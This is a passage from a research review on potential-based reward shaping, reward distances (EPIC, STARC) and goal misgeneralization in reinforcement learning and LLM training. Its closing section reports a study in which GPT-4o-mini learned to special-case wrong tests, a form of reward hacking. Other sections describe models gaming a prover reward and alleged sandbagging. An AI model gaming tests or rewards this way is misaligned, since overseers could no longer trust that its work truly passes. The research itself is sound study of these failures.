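Φ(s) is a baseline, but the term with m is not, because the number of remaining steps depends on the model's outputs. Extra steps lower the return if m is positive and raise it if m is negative.

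Suppose a group contains the three-step correct answer above, a one-step correct answer and a one-step wrong answer. The step rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first, 0.5 for the second and −0.5 for the third, so m = 0.1. Subtracting m from each step reward and adding up the results for each answer gives the first 0.2 and the second 0.4, although both are correct. If the program had treated the three steps as one, both would get 1/3. The table shows what the tokens in each answer's first step would receive for other prompt potentials, before division by the standard deviation.

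| Potential of the prompt | Correct, three steps | Correct, one step | Wrong, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

Without shaping, step normalization discourages the opening of a correct answer because the answer took three steps. The bias disappears when the potential of the prompt equals the group's average score, here 2/3, because m is then zero. A potential that is too low favours short answers, and one that is too high favours long ones. If a designer estimated the potential once, from the starting model, it would become too low as the model improved. Training would then favour answers with fewer steps, without particularly favouring high-potential text.

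*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a bias against responses with more steps in training, though with scores from a process reward model instead of potential differences. The bias came from a baseline that counted steps, and the model learned to write its whole answer as one extremely long step. The paper avoids this by spreading the baseline over tokens.

The paper also found that adding up step scores made a model write more "thinking" steps and fewer that solved the problem. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), explains that a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones when scores are summed. Exact potential-based rewards prevent this because every wrong answer receives a total reward of −Φ(prompt), however promising its steps looked.

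### Credit for progress alone

In exact shaping, a step's credit includes all the rewards that follow it, so a later fall in potential cancels the earlier rise. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, credit each step only with its own rise. Their potential is the success rate of a "prover", a second model that tries to finish the partial answer. The weight on a step in the update is

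Q(s, a) + α × (change in the prover's chance of success),

where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, and α sets the strength of the extra term.

This rule can change which step training favours. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the prover succeeds 20% of the time after A and 50% after B. With α = 1, the weights are 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, apart from a shared baseline, so training favours B, the worse step for the model. If the prover's success rate were used as the potential in exact shaping, A would keep its lead of 0.1.

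The rule also gives a step credit for progress in responses that end wrongly, which Setlur and colleagues regard as the main benefit because it encourages exploration. The waypoint argument depends on the same kind of credit. The benefit disappears if the model acts as its own prover. The updates then have the same average direction as those from training on final answers alone but are 1 + α times as large, although Setlur and colleagues describe them as exactly the same.

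They trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Rewarding progress raised test accuracy by more than 7% over training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. With search at test time, the resulting model also solved many more of the problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. These problems were harder than the rest of the test set but of the same kind.

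In a variant that rewarded the prover's chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, the model began answer after answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover succeeds as often after this step as before it, so the step earns a high reward without making progress. The two rewards differ only by a baseline, the prover's chance of success before the step, and Setlur and colleagues note that the two would be equivalent if the algorithm could observe every possible action. They attribute the failure to noisier updates. Similar habits appeared in several runs, so the noise probably amplified something the starting model already tended to write. This is good evidence that equal average updates can still lead to different behaviour in a language model.

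Ai and colleagues also credit each segment of reasoning with the final score plus its own change in potential. They deliberately give up policy invariance by using a lower discount for longer segments to penalize verbosity. But even with a constant discount of 1, crediting each segment with only its own change in potential would break the invariance. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, their method raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points over GRPO and shortened responses by 23 to 32%. When they made the length penalty too strong, the model cut its reasoning short and accuracy collapsed.

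Their comparison with an older method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), is closer to a test of exact shaping. As they describe it, MRT gives a segment that starts from state s the advantage

R + α(R − Φ(s)) = (1 + α)R − αΦ(s).

The potential enters only as a baseline, so MRT should push the model in the same average direction as the final score alone. Its accuracy was close to GRPO's (51.9% against 52.1%, 57.1% against 55.6%, and 74.2% against 74.4%), but its responses were 24%, 22% and 14% shorter. Less noise, larger updates or other differences between the programs might explain this, and the comparison doesn't separate them. Models with similar accuracy can still behave considerably differently.

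Ai and colleagues argue that MRT encourages "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately enters a bad state to earn more by recovering. Late in training, they saw potential drop more often with MRT than with their own method. However, the segment that leads into the bad state gets no credit for the larger bonus that follows, so the formula doesn't reward this strategy on average. The drops show that the model took more backward steps, but they are only weak evidence that it did so on purpose.

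Other recent papers draw ideas from the theorem. *PGPO* (2026) turns one-step changes in potential into an advantage signal for models that act over several turns. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) calls potential-based shaping a "normative model" for giving credit to steps in a proof. It claims no formal guarantee because the true chance of success is unknown, and most of these methods warrant the same caution.

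### Spreading the final score over the response

Chan and colleagues divide the reward model's final score among the tokens in proportion to its attention weights, which indicate how much it drew on each token. They prove that this is potential-based shaping, but their potential includes the score of the finished response, which a partial text doesn't determine unless the language model always continues it the same way. The optimal policy still doesn't change, because the rewards for each response add up to a fixed multiple of its original score.

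The updates do change, however. Suppose one choice of last token leads to a score of 8 and another to 4, and the last token has 40% of the attention in both cases. If the whole score is spread across the tokens by attention, the last token receives 3.2 or 1.6, so the difference between the two choices shrinks from 4 to 1.6. The rest of the difference goes to earlier tokens, which the last token couldn't have influenced. A true potential would preserve the difference of 4.

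When GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews, the method matched the best reward from ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. Its average reward during training was 8.32, against 7.21 for ordinary training, on that task and 6.55 against 5.78 in dialogue. The difference in summarization was within the margin of error. An automated judge preferred its dialogue responses 69% of the time. *SCAR* (2025) objects that attention is only a rough guide to which tokens deserve credit. But in dialogue, most of the gain came from simply spreading the score evenly across tokens, which adds no information and gave an average reward of 6.44.

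The timing of the reward may explain much of this. Chan and colleagues used PPO, which has a critic. With an untrained critic and λ = 0.95, a reward on the current token counts in full, but a reward 100 tokens ahead counts for 0.6% of its value. In the film-review task, ordinary training became unstable as responses grew longer, while all the methods that spread the reward remained stable.

None of these studies measured what the models came to favour. They report accuracy, reward, response length and judges' preferences. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore whether their method makes a model exploit flaws in the reward model. Ai and colleagues ran benchmarks outside the training distribution, but to check whether the reasoning gains generalised. The habit of rephrasing comes closest to a learned preference for a waypoint, but Setlur and colleagues don't report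 whether the model would keep it on tasks where rephrasing led to worse answers.

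## Would an agent that adopted the shaped reward as its goal act differently?

An agent could also come to value the extra rewards more directly, by adopting the shaped reward as its goal and planning to collect as much of it as possible. Turner doubts that training makes agents want reward at all. Shaping also can't have this effect when every update is the same with and without it, because the two finished networks are then identical. But where shaping changes the updates, an agent might learn to pursue the extra reward along with the task's own reward. Whether this would give it a different goal depends on how it plans.

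### Why the goal may be the same

The 1999 theorem holds for any transition probabilities. Suppose a planner looks ahead to the end of the episode and discounts with the same γ as the shaping formula. It will then choose equally well by either reward, in the training environment and in any other environment with the same states. (If γ = 1, episodes must eventually end.)

Suppose the corridor has γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the goal is moved behind s0. For a planner at s1, turning round and walking to the goal is worth 1 under the original reward, and going on to s2 and quitting is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, the values are 2/3 and −1/3. Both are lower by Φ(s1) = 1/3, so the planner still turns round. An agent that had only learned to step forward might not, because it doesn't work out a new route as a planner does.

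Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two reward functions equivalent if potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number turn one into the other. For a fixed discount factor γ, equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities and starting states.

*Calculus on MDPs* explains this with an analogy from physics. The work needed to lift a weight depends only on its starting and ending heights, because gravity is the gradient, or slope, of a potential. The shaping reward is a discounted version of such a slope, so its total over an endless path depends only on the starting state. The paper also proves the reverse, that any bounded reward with this property must be the discounted slope of some potential.

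*Calculus on MDPs* also strengthens the original proof that no added reward other than potential-based shaping is safe in general. That proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so an agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. In practice, a designer may know that the task is a grid and be unsure only where the walls are. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition in such cases, provided that whenever two different states can follow the current one, different actions might lead to them. So if an agent adopts any other kind of added reward, its optimal behaviour will differ for some task in some environment consistent with the designer's knowledge.

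### Which judgements shaping changes

A reward function determines other quantities besides the set of optimal policies. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function preserve which of these quantities. The table gives their results for potential-based shaping.

| Quantity | Does shaping change it? |
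|---|---|
| Optimal policies | No |
| A policy that favours actions in proportion to e raised to a multiple of their optimal advantage | No |
| The policy that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness | No |
| Q-values | Yes |
| Preferences between complete episodes | No, if every possible starting state has the same potential |
| Preferences between fragments of episodes | Yes |

The second and third rows extend the case for "no" to planners that make mistakes or act partly at random. The fifth row connects shaping with decision theory, where adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes no preference between gambles. Skalse and colleagues prove that for gambles over complete episodes, the corresponding changes to a reward are positive scaling and shaping with a potential that is the same at every starting state. On this view, the shaped agent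 has the same goal measured on a different scale.

If the starting states have different potentials, the shaped reward changes the agent's preferences in one respect, namely where it would rather start. With γ = 1, a corridor agent that could choose its starting square would be indifferent between s0 and s2 under the original reward, because it can reach the goal from either. Under the shaped reward, it would choose s0, because the walk to the goal is worth 1 from s0 and only 1/3 from s2. The theorem does not cover this choice because it treats the start as fixed.

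The last row matters most for how a shaped agent can act differently. Stepping from s0 to s1 and staying at s0 both earn 0 under the original reward, but under the shaped reward stepping earns 1/3 and staying still earns 0. An agent that judges each step by its shaped reward alone, ignoring the later rewards that cancel this difference, prefers stepping to s1.

Agreement in the training environment alone is much weaker than equivalence. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling, and changes that keep the average immediate reward of every action in every state the same. Changes of the last kind may not preserve that ranking in another environment. Suppose a step forward succeeds 80% of the time on a slippery floor. A reward of 1 for trying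 and a reward of 1.25 for succeeding both average 1. On a dry floor, where every step succeeds, they average 1 and 1.25, which could change which of two routes is better. Skalse and colleagues show that such changes can produce any average reward for the actions whose outcomes differ in the new environment. Shaping does not carry this risk, because its terms cancel however likely each outcome is.

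### Distances that ignore shaping

Researchers who train a program to learn a reward function from people need to know how far it is from the intended one. Comparing the two number by number would make a shaped reward look very different from the original. Gleave and colleagues therefore designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first removes the shaping. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

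R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn at random. If a designer had added a potential, the reward would contain −Φ(s), and subtracting the average reward for leaving s would add Φ(s) back. The terms in Φ(s′) cancel in the same way. EPIC then measures how closely the two adjusted rewards rise and fall together, on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (opposite).

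On a small grid, a sparse reward and a shaped version of it have an EPIC distance of 0. Two other rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though they have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, a detour around a cliff is worthwhile under one of these two rewards but not the other, a difference that testing behaviour on the non-slippery grid would not have revealed.

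Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by planning for one reward instead of the other, even under new transition probabilities. The guarantee is only useful if the comparison covers the transitions the agent will make. To test this, they learned rewards in one maze and used them to train new agents in a maze with the wall moved. Agents trained on the true reward had an average return of −6.59 in the new maze. Agents trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from it averaged −6.30 and −5.04, while those trained on two at 0.572 and 0.776 averaged −22.7 and −29.0. Policies trained in the first maze ran into the moved wall, so a reward can carry over to a new environment even when a policy trained on it does not.

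Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a particular environment. A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, measured against the range of returns available, and they show that EPIC gives no such guarantee. One of their methods for removing shaping replaces each reward with

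average of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is that policy's advantage, the same quantity that potential-based shaping leaves unchanged during training. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version's correlation with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

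These distances are harder to measure in large environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC's adjusted rewards exactly requires access to every transition. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and its own shaped version, though the true distance is 0. They attribute this to sampling noise, which can only push the estimate up. The shaped reward's estimated distance was still smaller than those of a partly wrong reward (1.26), a random one (1.38) and the exact opposite (1.71).

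Even a perfectly measured EPIC distance would not predict how training turns out. Gleave and colleagues wanted to separate faults in a reward from faults in the algorithm that optimizes it, so they designed EPIC to leave out the learning process. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, whether agents learned anything depended on how the potential was shifted, but the rewards shaped with those potentials are all at distance 0 from one another. In the maze experiment, the two poor rewards had each been learned alongside a policy, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New agents trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7 there. A distance of 0 supports a claim only about ideal planners, and real agents can fall short of that ideal in several ways.

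### A short planning horizon

Suppose the planner adds up the rewards of only the next H steps. The shaping rewards along that path add up to

γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

The first term disappears with an unlimited horizon but remains with a horizon of H steps, and the agent can affect it by choosing which state to end in. The agent therefore plans as if it would receive an extra reward of γᴴΦ(s_H) for its final state.

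In this variant, the goal is back beyond s2, the corridor has a side room, and γ = 1. One step from s0 takes the agent into the room, and the next step ends the episode with a reward of 0.5.

| Plan from s0 | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Side room, two steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forward to s2, two steps | 0 | 2/3 |
| Forward to the goal, three steps | 1 | 1 |

With an unlimited horizon, both agents go to the goal. A two-step planner doesn't consider the last row. It takes the 0.5 under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it walks on because that earns 2/3. Once it reaches s1, the goal is within two steps, so it continues.

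Shaping has improved the agent's behaviour here because the potential stands in for rewards beyond its planning horizon. But if a wall blocks the way from s2 to the goal, the two-step planner with the shaped reward still walks to s2 and gives up the side room. It then stays at s2, because it loses no reward by pushing against the wall and loses 1/3 with every step back. To an observer, the agent would appear to value the waypoint for its own sake.

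With γ = 0.99, the extra reward is 98% of the potential Φ(s_H) for a planner that looks two steps ahead, 37% for one that looks a hundred steps ahead and less than 1% for one that looks five hundred steps ahead. With γ = 1 it does not shrink, and it disappears only if the plan reaches the end of the episode. Many planners also add an estimate of the return after their last planned step. If that estimate includes the −Φ(s_H) that shaping causes, the extra reward cancels, as it does with a critic that has learned the shift.

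### A different discount

The cancellation also fails if the agent cares about the future more or less than the training algorithm did. Suppose the shaping formula uses γ and the agent discounts with γ₂. The shaping rewards are then worth

Σ γ₂ᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Combining the entry and exit terms for each state, as for the lagging critic, gives

−Φ(s₀) + Σ γ₂ᵗ⁻¹(γ − γ₂)Φ(sₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

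If γ₂ is lower than γ, the agent in effect gets extra reward for every step it spends in a high-potential state. If γ₂ is higher, it loses reward there. The earlier example, where leaving the discount out of the formula made it better to move back and forth between s1 and s2, was the first case, with γ = 1 in the formula and γ₂ = 0.9 in the agent.

For a less extreme case, let γ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9, and allow the agent to wait at s2. Leaving out the fixed −Φ(s₀), entering the goal is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth

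0.09 × Φ(s2) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 × Φ(s2).

With the original potential of 2/3, waiting is worth only 0.6, so the agent enters the goal. With the tripled potential, waiting is worth 1.8, and the agent never enters. Waiting can't beat an available goal here unless the potential exceeds the reward ahead, because the factor multiplying Φ(s2) is always below 1. But if a wall blocks the goal, even the original potential can change what the agent does. Going back from s2 to the side room is worth about 0.39 (with a potential of 0 in the room) and waiting is worth 0.6, so the agent stays at s2, whereas under the original reward it would go back.

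*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this result while studying how to infer someone's reward function from their behaviour. Whenever actions can affect what happens next, there are two rewards that differ only by shaping for one discount but have different optimal policies for another. The paper suggests that nearly equal discounts would lead to similar policies, but leaves that case for later work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed. However small the error in the discount, the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one can exceed any value below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is large because the measure, as defined in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), runs from 0 to 1.

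These are worst cases over all potentials. A tiny difference in discount can matter if the potential is enormous, because the reward it adds is the difference multiplied by the potential. For the modest potentials that designers usually choose, a small difference should have a small effect.

### Learning only part of the reward

An agent might also learn only part of the shaping reward, for example by seeking the bonus for a rise in potential but ignoring the penalty for a fall. It can then get more of what it values by pacing between s0 and s1 than by walking to the goal, like the corridor agent that got a plain bonus for every forward step. This can happen even though the training reward was exactly potential-based.

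Training might teach one half better than the other, because a trained agent that walks straight to the goal with γ = 1 gets 1/3 on every step. It receives the penalty for leaving s2 only as part of the last 1/3, combined with the reward for the goal. "Each step forward earns 1/3" fits this experience, which doesn't show the penalty for a step back. The agent did take backward steps early in training, so it would make this mistake only if it had forgotten them or never learned much from them.

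The agent may also have to guess the potential of states it has never seen. A wrong guess alone doesn't change its behaviour, since the theorem holds for any potential. An agent that assigns a new red-tiled room a potential of 100 will act as before if it gains that amount on entering, loses it on leaving, and plans over the full horizon with the right discount. The guess matters if the agent doesn't subtract the potential on leaving, or if the new state ends the episode. Terminal states must have zero potential, so a wrong guess there can make a worthless exit that looks like s2 seem better than the goal.

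Such mistakes are hard to detect from the training environment. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on a random agent's movements, was 0.017, lower than for either good learned reward. But agents trained on Mirage got returns of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward in the same maze. When the comparison also included the movements of an expert, which often went round the wall, the distance rose to 0.397.

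### What a shard-style account would expect

Partial learning fits a shard-style account best. In the theorem, the penalty for leaving s2 cancels the bonus for reaching it. If the raw rewards instead built separate decision influences, the bonus would make the agent more likely to approach s2 and the penalty would make it less likely to leave. Both would keep it near s2, so they would not cancel. This strong version of the account still fails wherever the algorithm removes the shaping terms before they reach the policy.

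A short horizon also fits the account fairly well. In Udell's example, a baby reaches for a lollipop when a red disk comes into view, without adding up the long-term consequences. An influence that acts this way resembles a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. The account gives no particular reason to expect a changed discount, which requires an agent to adopt the whole shaped reward and then weigh it differently over time.

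*Calculus on MDPs* suggests a first test for whether shaping has failed to cancel out, whatever the cause. Exact shaping adds the same amount to any two two-step routes that start and end in the same states. If the routes' task rewards are also equal, a full-horizon planner with the right discount should be indifferent between them, even if one passes through a high-potential square. A preference for that square would be a sign that the cancellation has failed, although a two-step planner would also pass the test. Other behaviour helps identify the cause of the failure.

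| Cause | What the agent in effect seeks | Behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | High potential at the end of its plan | It gives up the side room for a dead end at s2, but stops doing so when it plans far enough ahead |
| Lower discount | Time in high-potential states | It waits at s2 however far ahead it plans |
| Bonus learned without the charge | Repeated rises in potential | It leaves s2 and comes back, again and again |
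| Potential carried over to a new ending | Endings that look like high-potential states | It takes a worthless exit that resembles s2 |

Waiting and pacing are the easiest behaviors to tell apart. An agent that seeks only the bonus earns nothing by standing still, while one with a lower discount factor does best by staying where the potential is highest.

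## Can agents trained toward the same optimum learn different goals?

An agent can learn the best behaviour for its training task and then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah proposed. Experiments on it show that optimal behaviour in training does not determine which goal an agent learns. The experiments described here varied the training levels, the training objective or the prompts, but not potential-based shaping, so they provide only indirect evidence about shaping.

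### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe their experiments as the first demonstrations of the effect. One uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels and always put the coin next to the wall at the right end. In those levels, going to the coin and going right are the same behaviour, so both goals earn the same return.

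When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. The trained agents reached the coin more often than that, so it still had some influence on them.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and raising that share increased the effect. The incentive behind this change is small, since an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10 points in one level out of fifty, or 2% of the available reward.

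Random coin placement changes the set of optimal policies, because always going right is no longer optimal once a few coins lie elsewhere. Potential-based shaping can't change that set, since it leaves equally good policies equally good. Even a potential that refers to the coin wouldn't help. If the potential is minus the distance to the coin, then in the original training levels it is in effect also minus the distance to the end of the level, so the agent receives the same shaping rewards whichever distance the designer had in mind.

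### Corners, colours and keys

In another task, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always led to the cheese.

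In a different maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was not a cue. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials (excluding mazes where the path to the gem crossed the line). The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

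The task closest to the waypoint argument involves keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in the test this ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them and the delay lowered its discounted return. It occasionally tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show what the agent is already carrying.

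An agent can therefore become attached to a waypoint that never earned it a reward. This fits Turner's expectation that agents come to want useful things for their own sake. The waypoint argument is also strongest when the waypoint is necessary, as it was here, since no agent could open a chest without first picking up a key. But key-seeking in a shaped agent would be little evidence by itself that shaping had changed the agent's values, because an unshaped agent also seeks keys.

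Shaping certainly changes an agent's value estimates, but the CoinRun agents show why this is weak evidence of a change in its learned values. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. In this new situation, the critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right, even though the critic, which shared most of its network, had learned to rate the wall highly.

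"Goal" may not be the right word here. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of an agent's movements, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it has a fixed response to each observation. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little of the intended reward but its movements are more probable under the first explanation. When they tested this on scripted movements in a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun "the agent's goal is to go right" remains an informal description. A description such as "go to a tall wall" would also have fitted the first test, and they ruled it out only with the experiment on the end wall.

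### One reward, two training objectives

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, kept the reward the same and changed the training objective. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over the training levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. Regret is the gap between the policy's return in a level and the best possible return there.

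They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal there can lose some of the true reward. Their first theorem shows that if such levels are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal on average. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, training stops at any policy within 0.05 of the best average, and 1% of levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If the agent later meets only distinguishing levels, and can lose more than 0.5 in each by pursuing the wrong goal, its average return may be more than 0.5 below the best possible. The theorem shows only that such a policy is acceptable, not how likely training is to find it.

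According to the paper's second theorem, this can't happen under minimax regret. The agent can observe which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.05 of that has a regret of at most 0.05 on any mix of levels it meets later.

If every level has some chance of appearing in training, the two objectives have the same optimal policies, which are those that act optimally in every level. The objectives differ only in which policies count as near-optimal. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the optimum may not determine what an agent learns, even if it singles out the intended goal.

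Shaping changes neither objective's verdict on a policy, because regret and the shortfall in average return are both gaps between policies, which shaping preserves.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly what share agents needed to reliably learn the intended goal under ordinary training.

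| Task | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is usually in the top left corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Find cheese that is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests | Collect more keys than needed | 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well in ordinary levels but pursued the wrong goal in levels that distinguished between the goals. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every task.

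For the minimax objective, a second program estimated the agent's regret in each level and gave the agent high-regret levels more often. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which also edited levels to make similar ones, worked in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 were. But this version needed the exact best return for each level, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated with a separate algorithm. When the program had to estimate the best return from the agent's attempts, the same version did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

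Both kinds of training used the same reward and the same PPO updates, but the agents learned different goals, mostly because the minimax method showed the agent more levels that distinguish between the goals. In practice, changing the objective changed the training data, as the random coins did.

### Inside a maze-solving network

These experiments provide only behavioural evidence of the agents' goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a 3.5-million-parameter maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner proposed and supervised the project. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

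Mini and colleagues first tested whether a maze's layout predicts if the agent will go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,200 mazes with a fork where the two routes separate, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or the fork. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context affects which one it follows.

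One of the three distances is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. They take its effect as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby triggers cheese-seeking, because a planner would care only about the number of steps. That would fit the shard account well, but the evidence is thin. Leaving this distance out lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Its coefficient is −0.516 in the model with three distances but +0.523 in a model with six, and it is zero or positive in four of the thirteen networks they compared.

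About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven channels, the high numbers appear where the cheese is. To test whether the network uses this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the contents of these channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

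They could also redirect the agent by changing one number out of 32,768. Setting one entry of channel 55 to 5.5 often made the agent walk to the matching place and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and actually moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

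Another set of interventions targeted the cheese and the corner separately. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent toward the top right. Doing both at once produced both effects. This resembles the picture of decision influences that each add points to the actions they favour, because one influence can change while the other stays in place.

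Other results fit that account less well. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the vector may affect what the network detects rather than how strongly it favours cheese. An agent with a single procedure for weighing the distance to the cheese against the distance to the corner would also go to the wrong place if that procedure received a false position for the cheese.

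The study gives good evidence that at least two things influence this network's choices and that their relative strength depends on the maze. It gives weaker evidence that each influence has its own mechanism, since Mini and colleagues found no channels for the corner. Both influences arose from a single reward for reaching cheese, without shaping.

### Correct answers and more cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked whether a language model can learn to cheat from honest answers. They used programming problems, each with a set of test cases, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

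The researchers first instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem and kept only those that did not hack, checking with another language model and by hand. This left 146 responses. They then trained the model to reproduce these responses with the instruction removed from the prompt.

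After the training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the training prompt kept the instruction, honest responses made the model hack less, as expected.

They attribute this to the model also learning from the reasoning it had written before each answer. Half of the selected responses mention a test case in their reasoning, 32% express an intention to pass the tests, and 20% note that a test is wrong. In one, the model considers working around the incorrect tests but then writes correct code. Removing the instruction taught the model to think about the tests without being told to, and this apparently led to more hacking.

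An alternative explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that does not visibly express it. This usually requires the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it to share an origin. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, which makes a purely subliminal effect unlikely. The result does not show that the reasoning was responsible. Several commenters suggested testing this by training on the code alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

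Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He said this view had helped him predict the result, though not in detail, and that few people before his 2022 essay had thought an agent's reasons for acting affect what it learns. His wording is close to a claim he had withdrawn as a general statement in November 2022.

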